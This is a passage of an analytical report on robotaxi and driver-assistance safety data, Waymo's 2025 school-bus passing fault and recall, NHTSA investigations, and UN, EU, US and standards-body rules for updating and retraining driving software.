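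Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The study depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate unless it volunteers the distance driven. IIHS and Waymo's researchers agree that this is a major weakness in the data. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. IIHS says the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

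Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say that Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads that the company had already mapped. Waymo notes that its record includes no significant snowfall. The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but a version that drives on other roads or in other weather will need new evidence.

### Tesla's record with a supervising driver

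Tesla's dossier compares people using FSD (Supervised) with people driving other Teslas themselves. One comparison group drove cars with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. The other drove mainly early Model S and Model X cars without them. The table shows how much lower the rate of major collisions was with FSD (Supervised) on different types of road in North America.

| Type of road | Compared with Teslas with active safety features | Compared with Teslas without them |
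|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% lower | 90% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 50% lower | 74% lower |
| Local access roads | 40% lower | 71% lower |

The first comparison is more informative because the cars in the second also differ in age and equipment. Tesla was right to separate the types of road. Motorways made up 63% of the distance driven with FSD (Supervised) in 2025 but only 46% of manual driving in the newer cars, so a single average would have favoured the software.

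Tesla relies on data from the cars themselves, which avoids the problem of unreported crashes. It gives airbag deployments as an example of a severe collision, and events that almost trigger an airbag as an example of a minor one. But a car can injure a pedestrian or cyclist without coming close to deploying an airbag, so counts of these events would miss some of these injuries.

Tesla's customers, unlike Waymo's driverless fleet, drive enough miles for the number of deaths to be informative. In 2025 they drove 1.9 billion miles in North America with FSD (Supervised) on the newer hardware. At the national rate, about 21 people would have died over that distance. However, the dossier's headline comparisons cover collisions, not deaths.

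The comparison does not account for driving conditions, so Tesla warns that it does not prove the software caused the differences. The company also says that the results reflect the whole system, including driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over. They therefore measure how safely a person and the software drive together and can't show how often the software would crash alone.

Waymo argues that a supervising driver may resolve situations that the software would otherwise have to handle. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound, because when a driver intervenes early, nobody finds out what the car would have done.

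Tesla's European tests covered 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributes to the software. By the zero-failure formula, this shows with 95% confidence only that such collisions occur less than once every 265,000 miles. American vehicles have a police-reported crash about once every 301,000 miles, and that figure includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

### Records that mix many versions

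Like Tesla's collision figures, Waymo's record does not separate software versions. Waymo says that dividing its driverless miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable statistics, and that researchers often pool data this way when studying other safety technologies.

Pooling data from all software versions makes sense for judging a company's overall effect on safety, but it can hide a serious regression in one version. Suppose one version drove 39 million of Waymo's 271 million miles, about ten weeks of driving at the current pace, and had twice as many injury crashes per mile as the others. The combined rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, which is still 80% below the human benchmark.

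The March 2026 edition of Waymo's data page implies a total of about 156 injury crashes, and the June edition about 183. The difference is 27 crashes in the second quarter, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The number of crashes with serious injuries or deaths did not change. The cars may have improved, but if the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would still have been about a 7% chance of 27 or fewer injury crashes. Even this one quarter includes driving by more than one version, because Waymo sent out its construction-zone update in June.

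## Finding and correcting faults after an update

Some faults get through a developer's tests and appear only in traffic. The developer then has to notice the problem, find its cause, limit the danger in the meantime, write a fix, test it and check on the road that it worked. Public records show these steps unusually clearly for a fault in Waymo's cars. In autumn 2025, Waymo noticed that its cars were more often driving past school buses that had stopped for children. It updated every affected car within eight weeks of the first event it linked to the fault. A year later, NHTSA was still asking whether the update had solved the problem.

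American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. State laws differ on whether this rule applies on four-lane roads and roads with a median, according to Education Week (2026).

### The release of 20 August

Waymo explained the fault in recall report 25E084, filed with NHTSA. Its cars already had features that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", such as city buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room, although the bus was still showing its stop signals.

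The features for making way were older than the release and had not caused this behaviour until they received different predictions. Testing those features with the old predictions could have missed the fault, and so could testing whether the new predictions were more accurate on average. To catch it, Waymo probably had to run the complete system through a long wait near a loading school bus.

| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
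|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet has the new release | – |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on with the stop arm still out | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive the fix | 44 |
| 17 November | The last affected cars receive it | 56 |
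| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles | 79 |

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, but the company recognized only later that it was the first of a series. Its cars were driving two million miles a week, and one odd event in that distance was not enough to show a pattern. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses.

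By then NHTSA had seen a media report from Atlanta, also about an event on 22 September. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel had stopped at a side street next to a school bus, then driven around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. Waymo doesn't say where its first known event took place, so the two may be the same.

After Waymo approved the fix, it took six days to reach the first cars and another 12 to reach the rest, because Waymo released it in stages. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the rollout, including about 5 million after Waymo approved the fix.

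The recall put the defect and its cause on the public record. It repaired nothing, because every affected car already had the new software, and Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify. Waymo had begun to analyse the risk on 30 October, but pressure from NHTSA may also have contributed to the recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's board made its decision eight days later.

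### Why this was not an exploratory error

Each of these cars ran a frozen model and took the action that its software rated best, so none was experimenting. The fault was a regression from fleet retraining, though perhaps only in a broad sense, because Waymo describes changes to its prediction "method", which could mean a retrained network, new code or both.

Central updates also made the fault easier to remove, because Waymo could diagnose one version and replace it in 3,067 cars within 12 days.

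The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, speculates that the fault came from a move towards end-to-end machine learning. He also argues that Waymo had driven most of its first 100 million miles on other software versions, so those miles could not show that the new one was safe. The case supports this argument, since a system with a very good record lost an ability it needs around children. But he overstates the problem when he calls the incidents "a collapse of Waymo's safety argument", because Waymo's rate of injury crashes stayed far below the human benchmark. However, that rate would not reveal this kind of danger until a car had hit someone.

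### Passes that the recall does not explain

The prediction fault probably caused only some of the incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, has videos of Waymo cars passing its buses from the first week of classes in August 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Education Week reported that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026. Most of the fleet did not have the faulty release until mid-September, so at least some of the earlier passes probably had another cause.

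Waymo's explanation applies to cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too soon, but Koopman says that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down.

One possible cause is that the cars sometimes failed to recognize the bus's signals. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo would have had little need for this data if the only problem had been that a car detected the signals and then made way. Besides the fix, the November release included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses.

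On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The lawyers concluded that the updates weren't working. But 5 November was only the first day of the rollout, so some or all of those five cars may still have had the old software.

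Later events are stronger evidence that problems remained. The district reported another pass on 1 December, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database, and more followed in January. By then every affected car had received the fix.

### The wrong answer in Austin

One of the January cases, in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, involved a human error, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's cars can send a question to a remote assistance worker, who gives information or advice but doesn't drive the car.

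A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction, and children were getting on. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No" after a fourth car had passed. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

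The car stopped and stayed where it was until a worker gave it wrong information, so the November fix may have worked exactly as Waymo intended. The failure came from the worker's answer and from a design that let the car proceed on one wrong answer.

Waymo could make this less likely by programming the car to stay put whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers, or by having a second worker confirm every "No". It makes sense to require more evidence for a "No", because a wrong "No" can send the car towards a child crossing the road, whereas a wrong "Yes" may hold up traffic for a few minutes.

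The NTSB has not yet established why the worker answered "No". The picture may have been poor or late, the question may have been confusing, or the worker may have made a mistake. The theoretical results on learners that ask for help assume a mentor who can recognize danger, but the worker in Austin gave the wrong answer even though the car requested help at the right moment.

The NTSB began its investigation, case HWY26FH007, on 23 January 2026. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the investigation also covers a Waymo vehicle passing a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January, and another pass on 25 March. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says the final report will likely take 12 to 24 months. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised wider concerns about how self-driving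 companies use remote workers.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a *recall query*, RQ26006, to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's opening document, which describes "a large number of reported incidents". NHTSA says that most of them happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. It will also investigate what caused these later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

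Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcome further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

NHTSA's statement and Waymo's reply can both be true. The faulty release was in most of the fleet for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished rolling out the fix, and almost a year has passed since then. To illustrate with invented incident counts, suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks, when the fleet drove about 18 million miles, and 30 more over the next 150 million miles. Sixty percent of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate per mile would have fallen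 by 82%.

Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure to this fault because school buses don't run at night or during the holidays. A better measure is the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. With those numbers, NHTSA could compare the rates before the August release, while the fault was present, and after the fix. Outsiders can't make this comparison because NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential.

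The Austin district counted 19 passes by 20 November, or about 1.5 a week, and 23 or 24 by mid-to-late January. That is four or five more in eight or nine weeks, or about one every two weeks. Passes continued but seem to have become less frequent, though the winter holidays account for part of the drop.

Waymo's clean record since March means more in cities where illegal passes of school buses are likely to be recorded. Austin has had cameras on all 519 of its school buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, so several months of term without a citation there would be good evidence of improvement. In a city without such cameras, a car could pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

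### Whether to stop driving near school buses

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined. It believed that the November update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

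Human drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based estimate that Education Week cites, but Koopman thinks Waymo's cars did worse. An assistant police chief in Austin counted 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 cars there and more than 7,000 by everyone else. Koopman calculates that this is 12 per 100 Waymo cars, compared with roughly 1 per 100 people in the area.

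That comparison exaggerates the difference, because robotaxis drive much further than private cars. Waymo's cars averaged about 650 miles a week, perhaps three times as far as a typical American car, and adjusting for that would reduce the ratio to about four to one. Most of the 24 violations also happened before the fix reached every car, so they don't test Waymo's claim about its updated cars.

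Waymo also points out that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. This is relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but an average over all driving is little evidence of how safe they are around school buses. Koopman proposes a stricter test, that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation. By that standard, robotaxis should hardly ever drive past a school bus's extended stop arm, because careful drivers hardly ever do.

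The best argument against the pause is that some passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead. The hours in the district's letter make up about a quarter of the week if they apply only on weekdays. Waymo's 200 cars in Austin would have driven around 32,000 miles a week during those hours. If people had driven all those miles at the human benchmark rate, there would have been about one extra injury crash every ten weeks. At the autumn rate, Waymo's cars would have passed about 15 school buses illegally over the same ten weeks. By a simple count of injuries, the pause would have been worthwhile only if more than about one in 15 of those passes hurt someone, which seems unlikely. But this count ignores severity, so it treats a passenger's bruise and a child's death as equal.

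Waymo also had narrower options. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or putting safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses. He notes that the Austin district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. He thinks Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain as soon as it knew its cars were handling them badly. The estimate above does not count against measures like these, because they would have kept most of the service running.

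Waymo has restricted its service after other faults. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles that might drive into standing water on faster roads, and limited where they could operate while it developed a fix, according to the recall summary *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). It did the same for 4,488 robotaxis in November because of the fault with closed freeway lanes, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026). When the Austin district demanded a pause, Waymo believed it had already solved the problem. But in October it knew about the fault and had no fix in its cars, and its recall report doesn't mention any restriction during those weeks.

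### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

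The order does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In its letter of December 2025, NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for videos of incidents whether or not the order required the company to report them. When the agency opened its first investigation in October, it had one incident on file, from the news. Waymo had reported none, although its own monitoring had already recorded at least one. NHTSA correctly judged from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others.

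The agency therefore depends on bystanders, journalists and school districts to learn of passes like these. Cities where people film the cars will seem to have more incidents than cities where nobody does. Unless there is a crash, the order doesn't require a company that looks carefully for its own faults to share what it finds. The company might prefer not to, because reporting a near miss could lead to an investigation.

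Once NHTSA knows about a problem, it can demand much more information. Its December letter asked Waymo when cars had requested remote assistance, what relevant software changes it had made since March 2020 and what changes it planned for the next 120 days. A company that fails to answer faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million, compared with $300 for an Austin ticket for passing a school bus.

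NHTSA also asked which software version each car was running during each incident. Investigators need this information to tell a regression from other causes. For the five times cars passed a bus in Austin after 5 November, it would show which cars already had the fix.

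## What vehicle regulations and safety standards require

Regulators used to approve vehicles on the assumption that they would stay the same for years. That assumption no longer holds for a fleet that receives a new driving policy every few weeks, and a car that learned on its own could change its policy every day. Regulators have responded by approving software versions, auditing the companies that produce them and requiring reports on vehicles in use. Their rules leave room for fleet retraining but almost none for in-vehicle online learning.

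### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties, but the technical requirements closely match.

| | Global Technical Regulation 26 | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China | 1958 Agreement, which includes the EU, Japan and South Korea |
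| Legal effect | None until a country writes it into its own law | Binding on treaty members that do not opt out |
| Who checks the car | Each country decides; in the US and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles | An authority approves the vehicle before sale, and other members accept the approval |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established on 24 June 2026 | Still a draft |

Twelve members, including the US, China, the EU, Japan and the UK, voted for the global regulation, according to *ADS* (2026) from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, which hosts WP.29. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

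Regulation 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members object. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

Neither version sets a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global regulation had only general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The overall standard is a competent and careful human driver. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service reporting than on pass/fail tests.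 A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case suits software that keeps changing because the developer has to explain why the tests cover what the car will meet. If the rules only set fixed tests, a developer could train each new version to pass them. But a safety case works only if the authority can judge the argument. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, the proposal for a UN working group on AI says approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) goes further and says no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the rules expect. The alliance represents carmakers and autonomous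 vehicle developers in the US and has an interest in lighter review, but its complaint is consistent with the UN proposal.

### An assumption or a prohibition

In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) describe the rule on in-vehicle learning in a heading as a prohibition on "self-modifying AI". Under that heading, they write that the framework assumes the software will not learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time.

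An assumption differs from a prohibition because it describes the systems that the rules were written for, rather than setting a requirement that a manufacturer can violate. A car that learned on the road would therefore fall outside the rules. Under Regulation 185, the assumption would probably have the same practical effect as a prohibition, because an authority would have no agreed way to approve such a car. The difference matters more in countries that write their own version of the global regulation, because they might copy the requirements into law and omit the assumption.

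The wording of related documents better fits an assumption that safety systems do not learn in the field. In December 2025, CLEPA and OICA, the associations for parts suppliers and car manufacturers, submitted *ADS* (2025), a paper on the draft global regulation whose full title refers to a "statement on use of artificial intelligence". Another document on AI in vehicles, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally in the field. It treats retraining as producing a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and reassess before releasing it as a controlled update. On either reading, a developer may keep learning from its fleet.

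### How the UN reached this position

WP.29's secretariat presented UNECE's discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2018) eight years before the new rules. By 2021 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, was discussing how learning in one car differs from learning across a fleet, which CLEPA had raised as an open issue.

*Views on Artificial Intelligence* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022) reproduces the minutes of a September 2022 GRVA meeting, where the delegates who spoke about online learning favoured controlling the software version by version. The manufacturers' representative agreed with FIA, the international motoring federation, that a new version of AI software needs approval before release if it affects something an authority has approved. An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency said developers would have to freeze and test such software first.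 The American expert questioned whether AI needed regulation at all.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions unless the manufacturer has them certified again. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the text in June 2024. GRVA, its working party on automated vehicles, had replaced "resolution" in the title with "guidance document" because the text was not mature enough, and Canada and the European Commission thought it needed no endorsement.

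The manufacturers therefore accepted early on that they would not sell cars that change their own driving behaviour. This was a small concession, since none of them was close to selling one. The harder question was what "significantly" meant.

### When an update needs new approval

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates in countries that use type approval. It requires the manufacturer to have an audited system for managing updates. Before sending one out, the manufacturer has to:

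1. identify the software in the affected vehicles and check that the update is compatible with it;
2. assess whether the update changes anything that an authority has approved;
3. if it does, obtain an extension of the approval or a new one;
4. make sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle in a safe state, and inform the user.

Vehicles carry an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. The number changes when a modification leads to an extended or new approval, so an inspector can check that a car matches its paperwork.

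The second step is easy for a new music player but hard for a retrained driving network. Retraining may alter millions of parameters and barely change how the car drives, or it may cause a serious regression. An authority can't tell which from the number of changed parameters, so it has to base its decision on tests of behaviour.

If every retrained network needed a full review, safety improvements would arrive later. Suppose a fleet, like Waymo's, has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and drives 3.9 million miles a week, and an update would prevent a tenth of those crashes. Delaying the update by 30 days would lead to about one extra injury crash. An update that raised the crash rate by half could run for nearly 12 weeks before the developer had enough data to notice, and would cause about 15 extra injury crashes in that time. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if the review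 stops such a regression at least once in every 13 updates. How often reviews would do so is unknown, and it would differ between a company with thorough internal tests and one without them.

Regulators have not settled where to set the threshold. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the topics for the second phase of work on the UN rules includes "system updates and thresholds". In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit a company's "AI management system", covering its data, training, testing and change control, instead of approving each updated model again. That would speed up fixes, but it would rely mostly on the company's own judgement, and a sound process can still release a bad version, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

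### What happens after approval

The new rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data and allow someone to disable the system remotely until it is authorized again.

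This is broader than NHTSA's order, which covers only crashes. But broad reporting also brings in trivial incidents. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that one threshold in the draft, based on "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy.

Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), come under a separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance, Regulation 171.

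### The EU, the US, the UK and China

The European Commission's regulation *laying down rules for the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2022) gave the EU its own approval procedure for driverless vehicles. It requires a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use. The EU amended the regulation in March 2026, revising, among other things, the definitions of "tactical" functions, such as deciding whether to overtake, and "operational" ones, such as small steering corrections. A developer could use that distinction to describe what an update changes. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to soon make Regulation 185 a condition for selling cars at Level 3 or above.

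The EU's AI Act affects self-driving cars mostly through vehicle-approval law, and it exempts them from most of the duties it places directly on high-risk AI. But when the Commission writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A carmaker therefore does not need a separate AI Act assessment for its driving system, but vehicle law may later impose similar requirements.

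In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without needing approval before sale, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. Waymo did not need any authority's approval before its school-bus fix reached the cars. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), treaty members are expected either to start incorporating a global regulation, in whole or in part, or to explain in writing why they cannot.

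American carmakers supported adopting the global regulation but oppose making it a precondition for deployment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that federal standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to check its own compliance, and that "competent and careful" is not. It also warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow down companies that update continuously. The warning is fair, though a review is also meant to slow some releases. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. NHTSA (2026) has also proposed keeping its crash-reporting rules for three more years in a lighter form.

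The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a goal of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers and makes a company answerable for how an authorized vehicle drives. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to make deployment in the UK possible. China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the country had based its national regulation on the draft global text and added more detailed provisions. Since February 2025, Chinese regulators have required manufacturers to file over-the-air updates before releasing them.

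### What the engineering standards add

Regulations require manufacturers to have a safety case, and engineering standards give more detail on what it should contain. ISO 26262, the standard for component faults, is of limited help when a neural network runs exactly as built and still makes bad decisions. Four other documents address this problem more directly.

**ISO 21448**, the standard for systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to make known hazardous scenarios safe and keeps looking for unknown ones after release. Each time a fleet is retrained, the new version can move scenarios between these groups. For example, if a car was known to handle motorcycles safely at dusk, but retraining makes it worse at this and nobody tests it again, that scenario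 becomes an unknown hazard.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, applies this thinking to AI components. It adds requirements for the argument that a model is safe, for monitoring in use, and for the training and test data, which it treats as a safety item with a specification and a history. The UN's AI group refers to this standard in its catalogue of 23 risks from AI in vehicles, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs. One of these risks is *concept drift*, in which the world changes and a frozen model's training no longer fits it. For example, a detector trained a year before electric scooters appeared in a city could perform worse once they arrived. A safety case can therefore stop being valid even if the software stays the same.

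**UL 4600**, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, which the developer must keep up to date. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or a list of road tests. Its most useful tool for a changing system is the *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to act, whether or not anyone was hurt.

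Some indicators count harm, such as crashes, and others count warning signs. A European Commission paper tested warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of ordinary drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and chance would score 0.5. Such indicators would give an earlier warning than crash counts. But the recordings were of human drivers, and a robotaxi that wrongly enters a closed lane may still be far from the car ahead.

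**AMLAS**, a method from the University of York, gives steps for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. They cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and integration into the vehicle. Each step produces evidence for a part of the argument, which makes it easier to see what a later change affects. *Transfer assurance* is the problem of carrying evidence from one model to another, such as a retrained version or a copy for a new city. The developer should trace each claim back to what it depended on and reuse the evidence only where that has not changed. The same applies to miles driven by an older version.

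### A retrained pedestrian detector

Suppose, for example, that a robotaxi drives on city streets at up to 30 mph. Its developer retrains the network that detects pedestrians, because the old version was slow to recognize people carrying large boxes. The rest of the software stays the same.

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 22 metres to stop from 30 mph. The developer therefore requires the network to detect pedestrians at 30 metres, and claims that the network misses fewer than one in 10,000 at that distance.

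| Claim in the safety case | Evidence for the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop within 22 metres | Track tests | Survives if the new network runs as fast as the old one |
| Detection at 30 metres leaves enough room | Calculation | Survives |
| The test recordings represent the city's streets | Comparison with fleet data | Survives if the developer did not train on them |
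| The network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 | 30,000 test encounters without a miss | Needs a complete new test |
| The car brakes for the pedestrians it detects | Closed-loop simulation | Needs new tests with the new network |
| The car rarely injures pedestrians | Record on the road | Counts only in part |

The first claim depends on the time the software takes as well as on the mechanical braking. If the new network needs an extra 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 1.3 metres before braking. It still stops within 30 metres, so the developer can correct the figure and keep the claim.

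A developer can easily make the third claim false by accident. The natural way to fix the problem with boxes is to train the new version on the recordings in which the old version failed. If some of those recordings came from the test set, the developer needs fresh ones to test the new version.

The fourth claim always needs new evidence, because it is about the part that changed. By the formula used earlier for miles without a death, 30,000 encounters without a miss support the claim with 95% confidence. With one miss, the developer would need about 47,000. Even a perfect result is weak evidence about small groups. If 300 of the encounters involve people in wheelchairs, having no misses among them shows only that the network misses fewer than one in 100 people in wheelchairs. To support a stronger claim about this group, the developer has to collect more recordings of them.

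Of the claims, engineers are most likely to carry over the fifth by mistake, because the braking software has not changed, although its input has. Suppose the software brakes when the detector is at least 70% confident, and the new network gives lower confidence scores for the same pedestrians. The detector could pass its own test and the car could still brake late. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way, when older features received new predictions.

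After release, the developer can keep testing the fourth claim with a safety performance indicator. If the fleet meets 50,000 pedestrians a day, the claim allows five misses a day, and 20 would show that it is false long before a crash did. During a staged rollout to 1% of the cars, however, the new version would meet only 500 pedestrians a day. Even at four times the permitted rate, it would miss about one every five days. The developer can also find late detections by checking the recording from before the car detected someone, but the count may leave out pedestrians whom the car never detected.

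The developer has to repeat perhaps half of the work for this update. A car that retrained itself every night would need the same checks each time, but there would be no engineers to do them.

### Should regulators bar in-vehicle learning?

The main argument for barring cars from learning in use is that safety evidence applies only to the version tested. An authority that approves a frozen model knows what will be on the road. If 20,000 cars each changed their own policy, none would still run the approved version, and the software identification number under Regulation 156 would no longer identify the software in them. People on the street would also be exposed to each change before anyone had tested it.

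A second argument is that crash investigators need to know what the car would have done in the same situation a minute earlier. This is already a concern for end-to-end driving models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has told the UN group that these models' decisions are hard to reproduce and trace to a cause, and by November 2026 it was proposing to discuss regulatory responses, including possible amendments to Regulation 185. This argument is weaker than the first because a car could save a copy of its parameters every time they changed.

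Opponents of a ban on learning after release can point out that rules usually set a level of safety and leave the method to the engineers. The UN group's own terms of reference call for performance-based, technology-neutral rules. A learning car might also be safer than a frozen one in some conditions, such as on a street whose layout changed yesterday. A ban would also be hard to define, because cars already estimate their tyres' grip and adjust their braking to it. This changes how they drive in real time, and nobody wants to forbid it.

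As a middle course, regulators could approve a range of changes in advance, as medical regulators do for some devices. A developer could let each car adjust its following distance between 1.8 and 2.5 seconds if the whole range had passed the tests. This works only when there are few settings. Three settings with ten values each give 1,000 combinations, which a simulator can test overnight. Twenty such settings give 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, and a driving network has millions of parameters.

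The case for a ban is therefore much stronger for the driving policy itself. A ban would also sacrifice little at present, because fleet retraining provides most of the benefit and no major developer describes cars that rewrite their own driving policy in traffic. A ban on small adjustments within tested limits would be hard to justify, and the rules should clearly exempt them. The UN group may add this exemption, since "software parameter adaptation" is on its list for the second phase of its work. That phase begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the group has to produce draft amendments by January 2029.

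## Adaptive systems in aviation and medicine

Aviation and medicine have dealt with self-adjusting systems for longer than the car industry. In the 1960s NASA flew a rocket plane whose controls adjusted themselves, and a pilot died when they failed. NASA later let a neural network learn during test flights. American medical regulators now approve some changes to AI software before the manufacturer makes them.

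### How the X-15's controller adjusted itself

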